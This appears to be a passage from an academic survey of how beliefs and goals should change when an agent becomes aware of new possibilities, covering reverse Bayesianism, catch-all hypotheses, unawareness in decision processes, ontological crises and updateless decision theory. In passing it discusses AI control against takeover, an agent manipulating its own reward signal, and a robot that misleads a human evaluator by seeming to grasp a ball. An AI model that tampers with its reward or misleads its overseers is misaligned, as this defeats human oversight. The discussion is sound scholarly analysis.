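Karni and Vierø do not regard this as a special weakness, since their rule does not determine the probabilities of new events just as conditioning does not determine an agent's initial probabilities. The parallel is fair, but it doesn't help the homeowner, who needs to know how likely the regulation is before he can decide whether to redesign the driveway.

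Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, leave fewer probabilities undetermined by assuming that the results of different acts are statistically independent. Suppose that Ann has always seemed certain to finish on time, while Ben has a 0.7 chance of doing so. The homeowner discovers that Ann could be late too, with probability 0.2. Independence then determines the probabilities of all four states: 0.56 for both on time, 0.24 for only Ann, 0.14 for only Ben and 0.06 for neither. However, the homeowner still needs another source for the 0.2. The assumption also fails when the results of different acts share a cause. Chakravarty and colleagues mention the risks of catching HIV from needles and from sex, which both depend on how common the virus is.

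### Discoveries that bear on old beliefs

Keeping the old probability ratios makes sense only if the discovery is irrelevant to them. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe cases where it is relevant. In one, someone is deciding whether to go to the cinema without knowing what is on. She has considered whether the film will be in French or German, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. Then she realizes that the language might be easy or hard to follow. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and would pick an easy film, and she associates easy language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely to her, relative to a comedy, than it did before, but reverse Bayesianism requires the ratio to stay the same.

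A defender might say that she should have worked this out earlier, since she already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she could not have without the idea of language difficulty. Another defense splits the episode into two steps. First her awareness grows and the ratios stay fixed, and then she learns something that changes them. But nothing happens at the second step that she could learn from. If one can always add such a step, the rule no longer constrains what anyone ends up believing.

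In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) found a different problem, which does not depend on evidence in the ordinary sense. In the example, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability 1/2 to the landlord and 1/2 to Bob. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so you also give 1/2 to "a tenant is singing". Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the landlord and "a tenant" stay equally likely, each keeps 1/2, since they cover all the cases. If the landlord and Bob also stay equally likely, Bob keeps 1/2 as well, which leaves zero for the other tenant.

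Preserving only the ratio between the landlord and Bob would repair the first case, since it allows, for example, 0.4 for each of them and 0.2 for the other tenant. Mahtani's second case shows that this does not work in general. You are about to see the toss of a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realize that some coins show Stonehenge there instead. Heads corresponds to the landlord and the lion to Bob, but preserving the ratio between them would push heads below 1/2, which is wrong for a fair coin. Tails should keep its probability, and the lion should lose some to Stonehenge.

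In both cases, two old descriptions that seemed equivalent turn out not to be, and the agent has to decide which of them keeps its old probability. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, therefore separates revising the set of possibilities from extending beliefs to the revised set, and argues that a theory of the first has to come before any rule for the second. In the 2006 model, the projections between spaces specify from the start how old and new possibilities correspond, but someone who has just thought of a second tenant has to work this out.

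de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, denies that the set of possibilities ever expands. In her view it always covers everything that could be the case, and a discovery lets the agent distinguish possibilities that she had lumped together. This defends the standard Bayesian framework, in which the total space is fixed, but it does not rescue reverse Bayesianism. De Canson treats the question of how probabilities should change as a separate one.

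### What the arguments for conditioning imply

Philosophers have several arguments for conditioning. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew adapted six of them to discoveries and found that they no longer all support the same rule.

Two of the arguments show that, among plans for responding to evidence, a plan to condition has the highest expected payoff under the agent's prior. But the agent has no probabilities for discoveries she has not yet made. Her prior therefore cannot rank plans for responding to them, so these arguments are compatible with any response to a discovery.

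Two others require the prior to be a weighted average of the posteriors the agent might adopt. An agent who violates this will accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. For discoveries, the requirement is very weak. Suppose you think your friend Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You could plan to raise "right" to 7/12 if you think of a distinction within the left, and to lower it to 5/12 if you think of one within the right. The plan is bizarre, but it meets the requirement because 7/12 and 5/12 average 1/2.

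The remaining two arguments use the prior to judge which posterior is best. If a discovery only splits old possibilities, the best posterior keeps every old probability. If it adds a possibility, the prior no longer covers all the cases, and again the arguments rule out no posterior.

Pettigrew thinks that even the rule for splitting is too strict. Suppose you assign a probability of 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal and, with no information about how common each view is, assign 1/4 to each of the four. Your probability that Jan is a liberal has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. Pettigrew finds this reasonable, since you would have started with these probabilities had you known of all four views. This example is less convincing than Mahtani's cases, because it makes your opinion of Jan depend on which group you happen to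 have subdivided. If you next learned of two kinds of conservative, the same reasoning would lower your probability that Jan is a liberal to 2/5.

Pettigrew also argues, independently of the example, that a prior guides you only as long as it still reflects how you see the world. A discovery can make you reconsider that view, as a bereavement or an illness can. He knows of no norm that determines when this should happen, so the response to a discovery is much less constrained than the response to evidence.

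One remaining constraint is that you should leave some probability for the new possibility, though the argument for this does not determine how much. Suppose you hear of a fourth view, "leftist", but still give 1/3 to each of the original three. You would pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3 if Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative respectively. You would break even in those three cases and lose £3 if Jan is a leftist, with no chance of a gain.

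### Slight doubt about the prior, and two experimental tests

An agent can also seem to break the rule even though she applies it everywhere. In Schipper's model, she is unsure which prior is right and acts on the one she considers most likely. Suppose she gives weight 0.9 to the prior (1/2, 1/2) on p and not-p, and weight 0.1 to the prior (2/3, 1/3). She acts on the first, so she treats p as having probability 1/2.

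She then conceives of q. The rule doesn't fix q's probability, so the favored prior has many possible updates. Schipper takes ten and divides the 0.9 equally among them, giving each a weight of 0.09. The rival has a single update, (3/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), with a weight of 0.10. (The note prints (2/4, 1/4, 1/16, 3/16) here, but that gives p a probability of 3/4, and an update of the rival must keep it at 2/3.) The rival's update is now the most likely single distribution, so she adopts it, and the probability of p rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

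The doubt can be arbitrarily small. If the favored prior's weight of 0.999 is split equally among a thousand updates, each has a weight of 0.000999, which is less than the rival's 0.001. But the result depends on her choosing one distribution and ignoring the rest. If she averaged them by weight, p would have a probability of about 0.517 both before and after the discovery, and she would obey the rule.

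Schipper suggests that reverse Bayesianism suits ordinary discoveries better than those that transform a person's outlook, and the limited experimental evidence is consistent with this. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) found that participants did not systematically deviate from the rule when the new situation contained elements of the old one. When a complete change of regime was possible, participants eventually abandoned their old model for a very different one. An earlier version of the paper, *Reverse Bayesianism*, reported two pre-registered experiments and also found that participants did not seem to expect an unknown event when they could not reasonably have foreseen it.

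In 2017 Ma and Schipper tested the axiom of invariant risk preferences by making people aware of additional outcomes in some lotteries. Schipper reports that they could not reject the axiom, but he points out that nothing in the experiment was transformative. Failing to find a deviation is also weaker evidence than measuring the predicted ratios precisely, and neither experiment shows that the rule is rational.

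### The catch-all

An agent who expects surprises can reserve some probability for a catch-all, a single hypothesis, "something else", that stands for everything she has not yet conceived of. Suppose she is drawing balls from an urn and gives probability 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to a color she has not seen, and then draws a green ball. In one of Schipper's examples, she splits the last 1/4 into 1/16 for green and 3/16 for colors still unseen. Red and blue keep their exact probabilities, not just their ratio, because green's probability is taken from the share reserved for unseen colors.

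Many philosophers have objected that the share of probability given to the catch-all hypothesis is arbitrary. Physicists in the 1890s could compare two classical theories by how well each fitted the evidence, but they could not judge "some theory nobody has thought of" this way because they could not say what it predicted. Several writers concluded that a Bayesian should either give the catch-all no definite probability or leave it out and work only with the hypotheses she has.

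De Canson replies that people can know something about a hypothesis without knowing its content. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and has thought only of novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, "something else" may be the best guess. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has a reason to expect the current one to be replaced. Familiar hypotheses can also be hard to assess, as when the recipient has no idea whether the giver prefers novels or poems. De Canson shows that catch-alls can sometimes be assessed, but her examples concern only their probability. To choose between actions, an agent also needs to know how good or bad the unknown outcomes would be.

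Anthony DiGiovanni uses this gap to criticize expected-value reasoning about the far future. Suppose a project moves one percentage point of probability from the catch-all to a known outcome worth 0.6. Its expected value is 0.01 × (0.6 − v), where v is the average value of everything in the catch-all. The project does good if v is below 0.6 and harm if v is above it. DiGiovanni argues that nobody can estimate v well enough to tell which, because the possibilities people have thought of are not representative of the rest. People tend to notice possibilities that interest them or that their acquaintances discuss.

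DiGiovanni applies the argument to AI control, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems even if their goals are wrong. Such work might prevent a takeover by AI, but it might also speed up AI development or make companies complacent. He represents these uncertainties with a set of probability distributions, and calls one strategy better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. AI control work has a higher expected value than doing nothing under some distributions and a lower one under others, so he suspends judgment about whether it is better from an impartial point of view.

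One reply is that the set of distributions is too wide. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend giving priority to the far future, doubt that any reasonable set includes a distribution on which reducing AI risk does almost no good. De Canson's argument offers some support, since we can have evidence about the catch-all without knowing what is in it. DiGiovanni's test is also demanding, because a single distribution that ranks the options differently is enough to block a comparison. But the reply requires evidence about the value of the unknown outcomes. The homeowner can ask how often similar building projects have run into unexpected trouble and what it cost, while no comparable record exists for attempts to influence the far future.

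## Artificial agents, 2010 to 2026: new actions, replaced ontologies and early commitments

The homeowner could have learned about the city's rules by asking around. An artificial agent may also need to search for possibilities it has not conceived of, starting with its own abilities. A humanoid robot can move in more than 20 independent ways, and its designers can program only a few of the useful combinations by hand.

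### Searching for unknown actions

In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) worked out when an agent's search for unknown actions can succeed. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which each action leads to a new state with some probability and earns a reward. Their agent knows only some of the available actions but realizes that there may be others, which is called awareness of unawareness. In any state, it can choose a special action, "explore", that may reveal a new one.

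Let D(1, t) be the chance that an agent's t-th attempt at exploring a state reveals a new action, given that one remains to be found and all earlier attempts failed. Suppose this chance is always below 1 and a missing action could improve the agent's reward. Then the agent can learn to play near-optimally if the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … is infinite, but no learning method can guarantee this if the sum is finite.

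For example, if D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9, and so on. The chance that the first t attempts all fail is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is 0.75 after one attempt and about 0.505 after a hundred, and never falls to 1/2. If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1) instead, the chance of failure is 1/(t + 1), which reaches 1% after 99 attempts. In general, the chance that all t attempts fail is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the first t values of D, so it goes to zero if S grows without limit.

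The speed of learning depends on how fast the sum grows. If it grows like log t, learning takes time polynomial in 1/δ, where δ is the risk of failure the agent accepts. If it grows only like log log t, learning takes time exponential in 1/δ. The negative result holds even if the agent knows how many actions it is missing and what reward they could bring, as a mathematician can know what a proof would be worth without knowing how it goes.

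Halpern and colleagues cite game-theoretic work on awareness, but they do not use its multiple state spaces or its unawareness operator. They also give the agent the discovery probabilities, which are as hard to justify as the probability of a catch-all. Assuming that these probabilities are known is reasonable when the possible actions form a finite set that the designers understand. A program that learns to fly a helicopter by testing random combinations of controls has a constant chance of finding a useful one, so the discovery probabilities sum to infinity and learning is fast. In a search for a proof, repeated failure may suggest that no proof exists, and it is much less clear what the probabilities should be.

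In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) described an agent that may be unaware of some actions and some variables, such as a gene that makes a drug harmful to its carriers. When the agent has performed badly enough, an expert tells it that a different action would have been better, without listing all the reasons. The agent eventually behaves near-optimally, and in experiments it learned faster when it kept its existing knowledge after each discovery. Innes and Lascarides compare the way the agent's set of hypotheses grows to reverse Bayesianism. However, they assume that the expert is cooperative, never wrong and fully informed about the decision problem, so someone must already be aware of everything that matters to the decision.

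### Mistakes that the evidence never exposes

An agent that does not know it is missing something has no reason to explore. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies this problem for agents with mistaken beliefs about causes. Its causal models are sets of equations that determine each variable from the others. An agent acts by setting some variables, then observes the results.

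In one of their examples, the governor of a colonial Indian city offers a bounty for dead cobras without considering that people might breed cobras. Each unit of the snake population lowers his utility by 2, and the bounty lowers it by 1. Without a bounty, the population is 1 and his utility is −2. He expects the bounty to reduce the population to 0, for a utility of −1. But people breed cobras, some escape, the population rises to 2 and his utility is −5. He cannot explain this with his model, so he adopts one that includes breeding, and he withdraws the bounty.

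Conditioning could not produce this change, because the governor gave the correct model probability zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore use a conditional probability system, which specifies the agent's beliefs after any evidence, including evidence he considered impossible. They interpret the beliefs he holds after a surprise as the analyst's description of how he will react, so he need not have them in mind beforehand. The correct model must still be on the analyst's list, and the theory does not explain how the governor comes to think of breeding.

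The governor's error became apparent because he acted on it. An imaginary tribe, the Aitions, pray every morning because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so they never see evidence against their belief. They are in a steady state, meaning their action is the best one given their beliefs, and what they observe when they take it does not change those beliefs.

If chance plays no role and the correct model is among the models she considers, an agent always ends up in a steady state, though possibly a mistaken one. When chance plays a role, she may never settle. Suppose she thinks that one of two levers pays 75% of the time and the other 50%, but does not know which is which. In fact, both pay 50%. Whichever lever she keeps pulling starts to look like the worse one, so she switches between them forever.

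To model awareness of unawareness, Halpern and colleagues add a chance ξ(a) that action a will reveal something the agent cannot foresee, and a value v* for such a discovery. The value of the action becomes

ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (its value according to her current beliefs).

Another rule updates ξ as she gains experience. Suppose the Aitions value each sunrise with prayer at 9 and discount each following day by a factor of 0.9. Praying forever is then worth 90. Skipping one day and returning to prayer is worth 81 if nothing surprising happens. If they value an unforeseen discovery at 100, they should skip a day only if the chance of one is above 9/19, or about 0.47.

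Halpern and colleagues say that this parallels Karni and Vierø's earlier work on awareness of unawareness, and they describe the governor as unaware of breeding. Their model is therefore close to the formal literature, although it uses causal equations instead of unawareness structures. The number v*, the agent's best guess at how good the unknown outcomes are, fills the gap that DiGiovanni pointed out in reasoning about the catch-all. But the model has no rule for choosing v*.

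### Goals stated in an ontology that the agent has replaced

The governor can revise his beliefs without changing his goals, because he still wants fewer snakes. But a discovery can also undermine a goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has a classical picture of physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case it can no longer tell which states satisfy the goal. This is an ontological crisis. The *Ontological Crisis* entry in the Alignment Forum's online reference work on AI alignment compares it to a believer's loss of faith in God, which can leave the believer's aims without a basis.

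De Blanc proposes to translate the agent's goal from the old ontology to the new one. Let U be a utility function on the old states, and let φ map each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The composite U∘φ then gives each new state its expected utility under that distribution. A goal defined in terms of the agent's sensory inputs would need no translation, since those inputs stay the same when the ontology changes. De Blanc rejects this option because designers care about the world outside the agent, and an agent that values a reward signal may try to manipulate the signal.

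To find φ, he looks for the translation that makes the two ontologies as interchangeable as possible. He also introduces a map back from old states to new ones, called φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. One can then predict the result of an action in the new ontology by a detour: translate the current state into the old ontology, predict the result there, and translate that result back. The quantity he minimizes adds up the errors of such predictions for every action and starting state, in both directions, together with the errors in predicting what the agent will observe. He measures each error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. (The printed formula also applies the return map to predicted observations, which is a slip, since that map takes only states.)

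In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has utility 1, while the other squares have utility 0. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best result from ten runs of a simple search was:

| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility |
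|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end. If its goal had been to stand on old square 3, new square 4 would have a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5.

In an unawareness structure, the modeler specifies the projections in advance, whereas φ comes from a search and can divide a new state between two old ones. A projection assigns each new state to a single old one, so none fits the corridor. If the middle square corresponds to old square 2, moving right from new square 2 leaves the agent in the same old square, although the old model predicts that it will reach square 3. If the middle square corresponds to old square 3, the same problem arises one step to the right. De Blanc addresses a harder case than the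 2006 model because the old ontology was wrong as well as incomplete. He works on a question also studied in the unawareness literature but does not draw on that literature, and his only reference is to a paper on a theoretical agent that maximizes its reward signal.

Because the composite averages old utilities, no new state can have a higher utility than the best old state or a lower one than the worst. This limit may be harmless when a discovery concerns only the means to a goal. For example, someone who learns that a firm faces a lawsuit can object to the cost because she already cares about money. The limit is more troubling if the discovery ought to change what she values, as when she first realizes that an animal can feel pain.

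De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models that have finitely many states and share the same actions and sensors, and the computation is impractical for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change.

A later approach identifies concepts that are certain to survive translation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latent variables, which are quantities they do not observe directly. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

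- **Mediation:** once one knows its value, the separate observations tell one nothing more about each other.
- **Redundancy:** one can work out its value from any one of the observations alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring any part reveals it. Given the temperature, the detailed states of distant parts are independent of each other.

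Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is natural, Bob can calculate it from his own, provided that his also explains all the dependence between the observations. With two observations, each determines Alice's variable on its own, so her variable is information that they share. Bob's variable accounts for all the shared information, so it must determine hers. The redundancy condition, that each observation determines Alice's variable on its own, is also necessary for the guarantee to hold for every such variable Bob might use, because he could use either observation as his variable. An approximate version of the result also holds.

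If Alice stands for the old ontology and Bob for the new one, this suggests that de Blanc's agent could keep a goal about temperature after it stops believing in classical atoms. But Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss utility functions, and many sets of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also requires the two models to agree on the observations. The corridor models disagree, since an agent that starts at the left end and moves right three times should see the right end in one model but not the other.

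Translation between ontologies also matters when people evaluate an AI system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a robot hand that appears on video to have grasped a ball but is only in front of it. If a person praises the robot because she believes it grasped the ball, a system that models her belief can correctly infer that she values the grasp. Lang and Forré show that, even though her exact concepts are unknown, a substitute set of features can represent her feedback and values if a linear map translates those features into hers consistently with her beliefs about what she observes. This map resembles de Blanc's, but it connects a model to a human evaluator instead of an agent's new ontology to its old one. The work is theoretical and includes only a preliminary proposal for building the features from large AI models.

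### Commitments made too early

Even an agent with a stable goal can regret a plan it made before an important discovery. The problem is most serious for "updateless" agents. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a glossary entry on the online forum LessWrong, explains that updateful agents change the probabilities they use to evaluate actions as evidence comes in. Updateless agents keep their original probabilities, choose the plan that looks best before any evidence arrives, and follow it whatever they observe.

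Such firmness can benefit an agent when others predict what it will do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who visibly throws out her steering wheel forces the other to swerve. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) worry that this gives advanced AI systems a reason to commit early, before they have thought of everything relevant.

In their version of the game, Alice faces an opponent who predicts her plan perfectly and responds in his own best interest. If she plans always to dare, he swerves and her utility is 0. If she plans to swerve when he dares, he dares and her utility is −1. Alice therefore plans to dare whatever happens. A crash would give her −10, but she has not conceived of a "crazy" opponent who dares regardless of her plan.

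Then she sees her opponent dare, and the possibility occurs to her. A closed-minded Alice keeps to her plan. An open-minded Alice works out the prior she should have had if she had known of both types from the start, and follows the best plan under that prior. She does not condition on having seen him dare. If the crazy type has prior probability p, always daring is worth −10p, since she crashes only against that type. Swerving when her opponent dares is worth −1 against either type, so she swerves if p is above 1/10.

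A normal opponent can exploit this by daring, because he predicts that it will make Alice think of the crazy type and swerve. She then gets −1 from an opponent who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues show that Alice cannot always have a policy that is both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable. A policy is ex-ante optimal if it is best under the prior she now endorses for the start of the game. It is unexploitable if no opponent can make her worse off against him by expanding her awareness. When p is above 1/10, only swerving is ex-ante optimal and only daring is unexploitable. Macé and colleagues prefer ex-ante optimality, and the example supports this preference. If Alice is known to always dare, a normal opponent swerves. Any opponent she sees daring must therefore be crazy, and she is certain to crash if she keeps to her policy.

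This work builds directly on the formal models, using a 2013 extension of unawareness structures to games that unfold over time. One game tree includes the crazy opponent and a poorer one omits him. Macé and colleagues leave the choice of p to some other theory. They consider reverse Bayesianism and note the objections to it, but it would not help in this game. Alice began with only one type of opponent in mind, so she has no old ratio to preserve, and reverse Bayesianism allows any value of p.

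The alignment researcher Abram Demski argued for open-mindedness on a different ground, that updateless decision theory (UDT) can prevent an agent from learning (*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, 2024). Suppose an agent's prior gives even odds to living on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward agents whose overall plan is updateful. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent will act to please the lizards even after it has overwhelming evidence that it is on Earth. Demski suggests that agents should eventually "face facts", for example by using a prior that takes in old evidence after a delay. A deeper reason is that people are unsure which prior to use, so they should not bind an AI system to their first attempt.

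One reader objected that ordinary Bayesian agents can also have absurd priors, such as a belief that a god will reward them after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that evidence can at least weaken such a belief in an agent that updates, whereas an updateless agent keeps giving Lizard World its original weight. Another reader argued that nobody can tell in general which updates are safe, since any of them might lead to worse outcomes in some environment. Demski proposed a compromise in which the agent accepts some of the disadvantages of updatelessness, but not indefinitely. The objection still holds in general, because a compromise also depends on which environments one expects.

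The 2024 essay also noted that no one had proved that UDT agents would choose to remain UDT agents. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of the theory.

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turned the defense into a concrete proposal. In its example, an AI system gives even odds to two hypotheses: that people value rainbows and that they value puppies. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 under the first, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 under the second. The system will soon learn which is true. If each hypothesis concerns only the world in which it is true, the best plan is to make whatever people turn out to value. That plan is worth 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

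But suppose the value under each hypothesis also includes what the system would have done in the other possible world. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing otherwise, or 100 on average, while the sensible plan is still worth 95. An updateless system would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people value puppies.

Demski proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. Each hypothesis's gain is measured against what it would get from an updateful system, and the chosen plan maximizes the product of these gains. Each hypothesis should then do at least as well as it would under updating, although a reader noted that the formula must explicitly rule out losses, since two negative numbers also have a positive product. Another reader thought that always making rainbows was correct under the stated assumptions. Demski acknowledges that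 if two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences, neither can gain without the other losing, so the rule no longer favors any improvement.

Neither of Demski's essays uses the formal models of unawareness. Lizard World and the taste for puppies are in the agent's prior from the start, and the bargaining cannot include a hypothesis that nobody has conceived of.
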